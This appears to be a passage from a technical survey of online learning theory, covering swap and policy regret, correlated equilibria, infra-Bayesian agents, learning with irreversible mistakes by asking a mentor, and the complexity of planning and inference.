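The commuter's total loss is 50. Always taking C would also have led to a loss of 50, and the other routes would have been worse, so the external regret is zero. But taking C on the days when the commuter took A, and changing nothing else, would have reduced the loss by 15. Swap regret is the most loss a learner could have avoided with a fixed rule of the form "whenever I chose this, choose that instead", and here it is 15.

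Low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by using any rule that replaces recommended actions with others. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a junction where a traffic light acts as the mediator. Crossing is worth 1 if the other driver waits, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each driver. A light that favours each driver half the time gives both an average payoff of 0.5, and neither gains by disobeying it. Without the light, in the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike, each crosses with probability 1/11. Their average payoff is then 0, and they crash in an average of one in 121 encounters.

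Players can reach such an equilibrium without a mediator, and each needs to know only their own payoffs. If everyone's average swap regret is at most ε, one can draw a past round at random and recommend to each player the action they took in it. A player's expected gain from applying a replacement rule to these recommendations equals the average gain the rule would have brought in the past, which is at most ε. According to Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, low swap regret also protects a learner from manipulation by opponents, who can exploit simple learners that have only low external regret.

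### Why Nash equilibria are harder to find

John Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. The standard example uses a network of up to 2ⁿ nodes in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given a node with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another end of a path. Another end must exist because the path from the given node can't loop back and has to stop somewhere, but following it may take up to 2ⁿ steps.

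Aaronson explains that finding a Nash equilibrium can't be NP-complete, because NP consists of yes-or-no problems and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In his view, PPAD-completeness is as close to NP-completeness as such a problem can come. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended the result to two.

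Allowing small errors makes the problem only a little easier. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that it remains PPAD-complete when the error may be as large as 1 divided by some polynomial in the number of actions n. For a constant error, an algorithm solves the problem in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), and Aviad Rubinstein showed that, under further assumptions, this is close to the best possible.

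Part of the contrast with correlated equilibrium holds without such assumptions. Peng and Rubinstein cite a proof that two players with n actions each, who know only their own payoffs, must exchange nearly n² bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium for some constant error. To find an approximate correlated equilibrium with a constant error, they need only a number of bits polynomial in log n.

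### The cost of low swap regret

For years, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's 2007 method was the best general way to achieve low swap regret. With N options, it needs on the order of N ln N/ε² rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε, which is infeasible when N is 2¹⁰⁰. Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, 2023) found methods whose number of rounds grows only as a power of log N when ε is constant.

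TreeSwap, the version by Dagan and colleagues, runs many copies of an ordinary learner such as Hedge. Suppose the ordinary learner reaches an average external regret of ε after M updates. TreeSwap arranges its copies in a tree with d levels and runs for Mᵈ rounds. A copy at the bottom updates after every round, a copy one level up after every M rounds, the next after every M² rounds, and so on. In each round, TreeSwap plays the average of the d active copies, one from each level.

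For the proof, let R_i be the average reward of the copies at level i, counting from the top. Let S_i be the average reward from using the best fixed option during each level-i copy's working life. Low external regret means that S_i − R_i is at most ε. A level-i copy keeps each of its choices for exactly the working life of one copy on the level below, so swapping those choices can gain at most S_(i+1) − R_i. Averaged over the levels, these gains come to at most

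ε + (S_d − S_0)/d ≤ ε + 1/d

because all the S terms in between cancel and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The table gives the number of rounds each method needs. It leaves out the constant in Blum and Mansour's bound and uses the best tree depth for TreeSwap, with Hedge as the ordinary learner.

| Average regret | Options | External regret, Hedge | Swap regret, Blum and Mansour | Swap regret, TreeSwap |
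|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2²⁰ | 28 | 6 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 139 | 4 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 2²⁰ | 174 | 4 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10²² |
| 0.2 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 867 | 2 × 10³³ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 3,466 | 9 × 10³³ | 10⁶¹ |

TreeSwap is a great improvement when there are very many options and a loose guarantee is enough. But an average regret of 0.5 is half the largest possible loss, and the number of rounds grows very quickly for smaller targets. Both teams proved that any learner needs either a number of rounds nearly proportional to N or one exponential in a power of 1/ε. TreeSwap also takes as much time per round as the ordinary learner inside it, so with Hedge it still updates N weights each round.

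Extra structure can also make low swap regret easier to achieve. When the options are points on a line and the losses are convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves a total swap regret of about √T. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) consider players with r unknown good strategies that beat all the others whatever the opponent does. They are motivated by AI debate, where most strings of words are not arguments. With a suitable optimizer, a learner can find the good strategies and reach a swap regret on the order of √(T·r³·log r), in time per round that doesn't depend on N. For ten good strategies and a million rounds, the swap regret is roughly 0.05 per round, ignoring constants.

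### Games where correlated equilibria are hard too

The usual view that correlated equilibria are easy to compute and Nash equilibria are hard applies to games whose actions can be listed. In poker, a strategy specifies a move for every possible situation, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. TreeSwap still finds a correlated equilibrium with any constant error in polynomial time, because poker-like games have efficient ordinary learners. But *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a target average swap regret that shrinks as a power of 1/d, where d measures the size of the game, every learner needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power.

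Nobody knows whether some other method could compute the equilibrium quickly for poker-like games. For a broader family of games, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, just like finding a Nash equilibrium. In their construction, one player picks a point x in a d-dimensional cube and tries to match the other player's point y. The other player tries to make y equal to f(x), where f is a continuous map from the cube to itself. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

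In a correlated equilibrium, the players could instead move around a cycle of points. The proof therefore replaces f with a slower map that moves only a small part of the way from x to f(x). A short cycle then stays in a small region, where all its steps are almost the same. Since the steps around a cycle add up to zero, each must be almost zero, so the cycle lies close to a fixed point of f. Running several copies at different speeds extends the argument to more complicated patterns.

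The result requires high accuracy and an equilibrium that fits in a list of polynomial length. A similar result for games with simpler payoffs depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI recently claimed a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues state their result conditionally until human experts have verified the proof.

### When the opponent reacts

External and swap regret both compare the learner with alternatives that face the same sequence of losses. That makes sense when predicting the weather, which the learner's choices don't affect, but less sense against an opponent who would have reacted differently to different choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into punishing every option equally.

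In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, defecting earns exactly one point more than cooperating in any given round, whatever the opponent does. The learner's external regret therefore equals the number of times it cooperates, and it can keep its regret low only by nearly always defecting. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects has no external regret and earns about 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, although it could have earned 3 per round by always cooperating.

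Policy regret corrects the benchmark by counting what the opponent would have done in response to the alternative:

Policy regret = E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

Here X_1 to X_t are the learner's actions up to round t, and the loss f_t may depend on all of them. The last sum is the total loss from taking action y in every round. In the example, a learner that always defects for a million rounds has a policy regret of about two million points.

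If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, Arora and colleagues can turn an ordinary learner into one with low policy regret. The new learner repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and then updates on the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent has forgotten everything earlier and reacts as if the learner had always played this way. If the ordinary learner's regret after J updates is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

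τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ

Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so m = 1. When EXP3, a standard learner whose only feedback is its own payoffs, plays a million rounds, this bound is smallest with batches of about 74 rounds. At that batch length, the bound guarantees an average of at least 2.83 points per round, close to the 3 points for constant cooperation.

Against an opponent with unlimited memory, no such guarantee is possible. Any learner with two options chooses one of them, call it A, first with probability at least one half. An adversary who knows which option is A can set the loss in every later round to 1 if the learner starts with A, and to 0 otherwise. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 500,000, while always choosing the other option would have given a loss of zero. The ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round both options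 always have the same loss. More computing power wouldn't help, because the first choice determines all later losses and the learner has no information when it makes that choice.

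## Guarantees when the world is larger than the agent and some mistakes are permanent

Unlike online learning, planning ahead requires a model of the world. Most guarantees for agents that plan ahead assume realizability, which bounded agents can rarely satisfy. Most of these guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. That assumption raises a separate problem, which more computing power cannot solve.

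### Why the true model doesn't fit in the agent

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would have an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity is far beyond the agent's. The agent is also part of the world. If the world also contains a second agent with the same computing power, a complete model has to include that agent and everything else.

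A Bayesian agent's own calculations don't warn it when all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the agent considers only the hypotheses 50% and 90%. After 1,000 flips, it typically gives odds of about 10³¹ to 1 that the coin is fair, and more data make it more confident. If somebody repeatedly offers it a bet that wins $1.10 on tails and loses $1 on heads, it accepts every time and loses an average of 37 cents per flip.

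### The grain of truth problem

Other learning agents can make realizability hard to achieve even in simple games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some prior weight, called a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other actually uses. But each player's actual strategy is the best response to their own prior, so the set of strategies the players consider has to contain the best responses to priors over that same set.

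*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The list then contains a best response to any prior over its strategies. This is no longer true if tit-for-tat is added, because a player who suspects that the other plays tit-for-tat may have a reason to offer cooperation again after a defection. The original strategies never do this, and tit-for-tat does it only after the other player has cooperated.

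A player could try to find a best response by running the other player's program. If both do so, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever moves. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced the oracles described earlier to break this loop. A player asks the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

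Leike and colleagues use these answers to choose actions. If actions a and b have expected values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and takes action a if the oracle answers that this is above one half. For values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the player takes a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle can choose at random. This matters in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so that in equilibrium both have to be unpredictable.

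The resulting class contains every computable policy. For every prior over the class that a program with the oracle can approximate from below, it also contains a best response. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the 2016 paper did not fully prove that Bayesian players converge in known games, and the newer paper does. In unknown games they may not converge. With suitable dogmatic priors, one player of matching pennies can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the other, who wants the coins to differ, always plays heads. The second player then wins a third of the rounds but could win all of them by playing the opposite of the pattern. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

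No program can compute a reflective oracle, so Leike and colleagues approximate one in stages. At stage k, their procedure proposes answer probabilities for the first k possible questions, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It checks them by running each program for k steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible lists of answers. The resulting oracle is only limit-computable, and all the players must use the same one. The theorem therefore proves that equally powerful agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but it assumes a resource that no bounded agent has. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes finding a general and natural class with this property as an open problem.

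### Hypotheses that leave things out

Another approach is to let hypotheses be incomplete. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, as a framework for learning from rewards without realizability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies only some features of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case consistent with it.

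In the version that Appel and Kosoy use for repeated decisions, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. The set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. The environment can pick a different member each round and can react to everything the agent has done. The agent's regret over T rounds is

Regret = T · max_a min_{μ in M(a)} E_μ[reward] − E[total reward]

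Suppose a delivery robot can take either a lift, which has a 70% chance of getting it to its destination on time, or a crowded corridor. Its hypothesis about the corridor is only that the chance of arriving on time is between 50% and 95%, depending on what people do. The lift has the better worst case, so a robot with low regret makes at least about 700 of 1,000 deliveries on time without needing a model of the people.

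Now suppose that people let the robot through at least 90% of the time, and that the robot also considers this hypothesis. Both hypotheses are true, and the guarantee applies to each, so the robot has to make about 900 deliveries on time. The agent must therefore exploit any regularity that its hypotheses describe, however pessimistic its other hypotheses are. But the guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability.

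Updating these hypotheses takes more than Bayes' rule, because which distribution is worst depends on the rewards in every possible future. If the agent ignored the futures it had ruled out, a different distribution might become the worst, and the agent might abandon a plan that was still good. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that the agent instead carries the value of those futures forward as a constant. For example, if a distribution gave them a probability of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.8, the constant is 0.4. They also built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the agent's situation never changes. In a test where part of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners.

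### Which of these bounds have fast algorithms

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for a learner who repeatedly chooses among options whose outcome probabilities are only partly specified. Later papers call these problems robust bandits. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class.

| Source | Problem | Regret | Polynomial-time algorithm |
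|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | Z²√T | None given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | Z√T | None given |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | Open problem |
| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of linear robust bandits | √T, times a polynomial in the size of the problem | Yes |

With 10 states, 4 actions and a million episodes of 10 steps each, the third bound is about 0.63 per episode, compared with 3.4 for an earlier bound. The improvement is in the amount of data the agent needs, and nobody has shown that a fast program can achieve it.

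In Kosoy and Pathak's special case, the options x are points in one ball, the outcomes y are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, that the average outcome must satisfy. The equations usually allow more than one average outcome, and an adversary chooses among them.

A simple version of their learner works in blocks of n rounds:

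1. It plays one option for the whole block and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
2. It keeps an ellipsoid of the averages it considers possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the new average lies outside.
3. For the next block, it picks an option for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the option with the best worst case.

Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n enlargements. The regret is on the order of n + T/√n, where the first term comes from blocks with surprises and the second from noise. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give an average regret of about 0.02. The full algorithm reduces this to about 0.001, ignoring the same factors as in the table. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

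Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner limits regret as well as running time. The running time must be polynomial, and the regret must be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero. Without the limit on regret, a slow learner could postpone an expensive computation until so many rounds had passed that its running time counted as polynomial in the amount of data. If the computation took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, for example, the learner could act without the result for about 10³⁰ rounds and still have an average regret that tends to zero.

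### Two doors

In all these problems, the agent faces the same options again in the next round or episode. This assumption fails when there are traps. In the earlier example of two doors that look the same, one door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0. Call the world L if the left door is safe and R if the right door is safe.

A learner that opens the left door with probability p has expected regret (1 − p)T in world L and pT in world R. The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and no learner can have sublinear regret in both worlds. Waiting outside doesn't help if it gives no reward and no information about which world the learner is in.

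As with an opponent who has unlimited memory, this limit comes from a lack of information, so more computing power doesn't remove it. When the learner chooses, it has observed the same things in both worlds, so p must be the same in both. Infra-Bayesian planning doesn't remove the limit either. An agent whose only hypothesis is that either door may be fatal has a worst-case value of zero, so it has no regret whichever door it opens.

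Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most regret bounds for agents in changing environments either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes and treat damage from earlier episodes as given. Algorithms built for such bounds explore at random, and an agent that tries a fatal action in 1% of rounds has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

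### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's solution lets the agent delegate any round to an advisor and observe which action the advisor chooses. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some ε. In the two-door example, a single delegation is enough, because if the advisor opens the left door, the agent can rule out world R.

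The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
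3. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

The agent can end up much better than its advisor. If all actions are safe, even an advisor who chooses at random meets both conditions.

If the agent looks about h rounds ahead, its total regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). For h = 10⁸, that would be a million units of reward, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations. But the regret bound also contains the factor

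(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t is roughly the cost of a recoverable mistake, measured in rounds of full reward. With 100 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, this factor is about 5,500. Since no agent can lose more than h, the bound is informative only if h is above 5,500⁴, or about 9 × 10¹⁴. At one action per second, that is 29 million years, even if the bound's remaining constant is 1.

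The agent also has to check all N hypotheses before acting and needs an optimal policy for each. This is practical for 100 small environments, but not for 2¹⁰⁰. The proof requires the true environment and the advisor's true behaviour to be among the hypotheses, so it assumes full realizability again.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, designed an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent needs no model of the environment, but it must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's policy. In each round it sees an input x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and copies the answer.

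The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes it. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds minus its own:

Regret = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action)

This total has to tend to zero as T grows. A small average risk per round isn't enough, because an agent with a 99.99% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

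The agent also needs to generalize from one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action for an input x′ is nearly as safe for a similar input x as the mentor's action for x itself. This assumption, which they call local generalization, limits the difference in safety to at most L times the distance between the inputs.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and L = 1. An adversary divides this range into 10,000 equal sections and chooses which of two actions is safe in each. The other action carries an average risk of 0.0025%. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of survival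 is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. For any sublinear number of questions, the adversary can choose the number of sections so that the agent's regret approaches 1, the worst possible value.

In this construction, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues proved a positive result for simpler classes of policies, those with finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn when an adversary chooses the inputs. Finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, is enough if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.

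The algorithm runs a version of Hedge on a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever Hedge proposes an action that the mentor has not already given for a nearby input. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and this distance rule limits the harm from each.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in an MDP with traps, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor opens the safe door and the agent opens the fatal one, the agent's regret is T − 1, and it can't reduce this by behaving well afterwards. If an algorithm's excess risk of catastrophe, summed over T rounds, is at most R, its reward regret is at most (T +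 1)·R, because an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor reaches states similar to the mentor's.

Their bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimension n | Share of rounds with a question after a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
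|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent becomes self-sufficient in the limit, but in a space of 100 dimensions it would still be asking about almost everything after a million rounds, because the number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent some initial examples so that it doesn't have to learn everything from questions.

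### How realistic the helper is

Some settings already have a suitable helper, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The helper must be able to answer before the agent acts, which is harder when a car is skidding than during scheduled surgery.

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but then guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor usually causes a catastrophe within a year, the agent may too. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but the proof requires that the advisor never take an unsafe action. Suppose an action in some state is fatal one time in a hundred, and the advisor takes it there once by mistake without harm. The agent then discards every hypothesis under which the advisor avoids that action, including the true one, and treats the action as safe there from then on.

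Local generalization is plausible for many physical quantities. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, local generalization may still hold under a better description that places the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs exact distances between situations. As Plaut and colleagues acknowledge, access to these distances amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

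Computation time is a further obstacle. The 2024 algorithm takes at least as many steps as the number of policies on its list times the number of rounds. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the list can contain up to 2 × 10⁵⁴ policies. Plaut and colleagues say their 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest looking for methods that avoid building such a list.

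## Worst-case hardness of planning and inference

Many of the agents described so far must find the best policy for a hypothesis before they can act. Kosoy's delegating agent, for example, does this at the start of every interval. How much computation this takes depends on how the hypothesis is written down, what the agent can observe and how far ahead it must plan. In the table, a short horizon has fewer steps than the model has states.

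| Planning problem | Source of the difficulty | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP written out state by state, short horizon | Every state is in the input | Polynomial time |
| Propositional planning | A short description covers exponentially many states | PSPACE-complete |
| Compactly described MDP | Actions also have random results | EXPTIME-complete |
| POMDP written out state by state, short horizon | The agent doesn't see the state | PSPACE-complete |
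| Team with separate observations, short horizon | No member knows what the others have seen | NEXP-complete |
| Planning with hidden states and no time limit | Plans have no maximum length | Undecidable |

### Short descriptions of large worlds

An MDP written out state by state lists every transition probability and every reward. Dynamic programming solves it by finding the best action in each state when one step is left, then using the resulting values to find the best action when two steps are left, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 10⁹ operations, or one second on a machine that performs a billion per second.

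A robot whose situation consists of 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, even if a few pages can describe what each action changes. The familiar planning methods take time polynomial in the number of states, but not in the length of the description (Helmert, 2009, *Computational complexity of classical planning*).

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple language for such descriptions. A state specifies which conditions are true and which are false. The agent can use an operator when its preconditions hold, and the operator then makes some conditions true and others false. The agent knows the starting state, and nothing happens at random. Describing how to move ten toy blocks on a table takes 110 conditions, such as "block A is on block B", and 900 operators.

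Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of operators reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each operator has only two preconditions and two effects. According to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, finding the shortest or the lowest-cost plan is also PSPACE-complete.

A program can search for a plan with little memory by trying every possible halfway state and searching for a plan for each half in the same way. With 100 true-or-false conditions, the shortest plan has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the program halves the problem at most 100 times and stores about 100 states at once, though the search takes an astronomical amount of time.

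Sometimes the plan itself is too long to carry out. Suppose 50 lamps are off, and the agent can switch a lamp on only if all the lamps before it are on, and doing so turns those earlier lamps off. The lamps therefore work as a binary counter, and turning them all on takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 steps, or about 36 million years at one step per second.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

A restricted version of the problem, in which no operator can make a condition false, is easier but still NP-complete. The proof translates satisfiability into planning. Take a formula made of clauses that each join up to three variables or negated variables with "or", such as

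(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

For each variable x, the planning problem has a condition T(x), meaning "the agent has chosen true for x", and a condition F(x), meaning "the agent has chosen false for x". For each clause j, it has a condition C(j), meaning "clause j is satisfied". All of these are false at the start. The operators are:

- If F(x) is false, make T(x) true.
- If T(x) is false, make F(x) true.
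- If T(x) is true, make C(j) true, for each clause j that contains x.
- If F(x) is true, make C(j) true, for each clause j that contains "not x".

The goal is to make every C(j) true. In the example, the agent can choose T(a), T(c) and F(b), and then satisfy each clause with one of these choices, taking six steps in all.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can reach the goal by making the corresponding choices. Conversely, suppose a plan reaches the goal. It can't have made both T(x) and F(x) true, because making either one true requires the other to be false, and nothing true ever becomes false. Its choices therefore form a consistent assignment, and each C(j) became true only because one of those choices satisfies clause j. So a plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

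With v variables and n clauses, the translation needs 2v + n conditions and at most 2v + 3n operators, so a fast planner would also solve satisfiability quickly. The restricted problem is in NP because a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions. Operators that undo earlier progress, as with the lamps, raise the difficulty to PSPACE.

Other restrictions make planning easy. Bylander gives a polynomial-time method for operators that each change one condition and never require a condition to be false. Researchers have not fully established which restrictions make planning easy and which leave it hard. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning with one precondition and one effect per operator is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP.

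### Chance, hidden states and teams

When actions have random results, the agent needs a decision for every state it might reach. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning in compactly described Markov decision processes is EXPTIME-complete if the horizon can be long. Dynamic programming over the full list of states solves such a problem in exponential time. Because P and EXPTIME differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every such problem, even if P = NP.

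A long horizon can have the same effect in an MDP with few states. One trillion takes only 13 digits to write, but dynamic programming needs a trillion rounds to plan that many steps ahead. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that planning is EXPTIME-hard when the horizon is written in digits.

Hidden states make planning difficult even if the horizon is short and the model is written out in full. The best action can depend on everything the agent has observed, and with 10 possible observations per step there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. The agent could instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, but even with probabilities limited to whole percentages, there are about 4 × 10¹² beliefs over 10 states and 5 × 10⁵⁸ over 100 states.

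Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Their proof takes a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula and turns it into a POMDP. The environment secretly picks one clause at random, the agent sets the first player's variables, and chance sets the second player's. The agent succeeds if the secret clause comes out true. Because it doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be certain of success only if it can make every clause true whatever values chance picks. Each state records only the clause, the current variable and whether the clause is true yet, so a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses needs about 20,000 states.

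Planning remains hard even when the agent is restricted to simpler policies. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) cites proofs that finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard, and that approximate planning is hard as well.

Planning for a team is harder still if its members can't share what they see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

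The proof uses a huge square grid and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, which then names a tile for that position. The team pays a penalty if the two tiles break a rule, or if the positions are the same but the tiles differ. To be sure of avoiding every penalty, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A single agent that saw both positions could name two tiles that fit together. If the grid has 2⁵⁰ squares on each side, the agents need only 200 steps to read their positions, but they must agree in advance on tiles for about 10³⁰ squares.

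Since P and NEXP differ, this problem has no polynomial-time solution either. Bernstein and colleagues expect every exact method to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps for an input of size n, an input of size 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

### Plans without a time limit

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon studied planning problems in which actions have random results, states are hidden and the number of steps is unlimited. They proved that no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. A program can try all plans in order of length and stop at the first one that succeeds often enough, but if there is no such plan, the search never ends. Even approximate answers are impossible in general, because no program can always distinguish a problem in which some plan succeeds 99% of the time from one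 in which every plan fails 99% of the time.

Many models discount later rewards, which makes approximate planning possible, although the exact question remains undecidable. If each step reduces the value of a reward by 1%, rewards more than 460 steps away make up less than 1% of the largest possible total. An agent that accepts an error of this size can stop planning there and solve a POMDP with a fixed horizon.

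### Correct models that an agent cannot query

An agent also has to work out what its observations imply. Large probabilistic models are often Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a small table of probabilities that depend on a few other variables. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard.

This is easy to see by building a network for a formula with 50 variables. Each variable is a fair coin. Each clause has a node that is true if the coins satisfy that clause, and a chain of "and" nodes combines the clauses. No node depends on more than three others. The last node is true with probability

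(number of satisfying assignments) / 2⁵⁰

so this probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Sampling avoids part of the problem. About 18,500 simulated runs of the network are enough to estimate any one node's probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. But an agent usually needs probabilities given its evidence. If that evidence has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, only about one simulated run in 10¹⁵ will match it.

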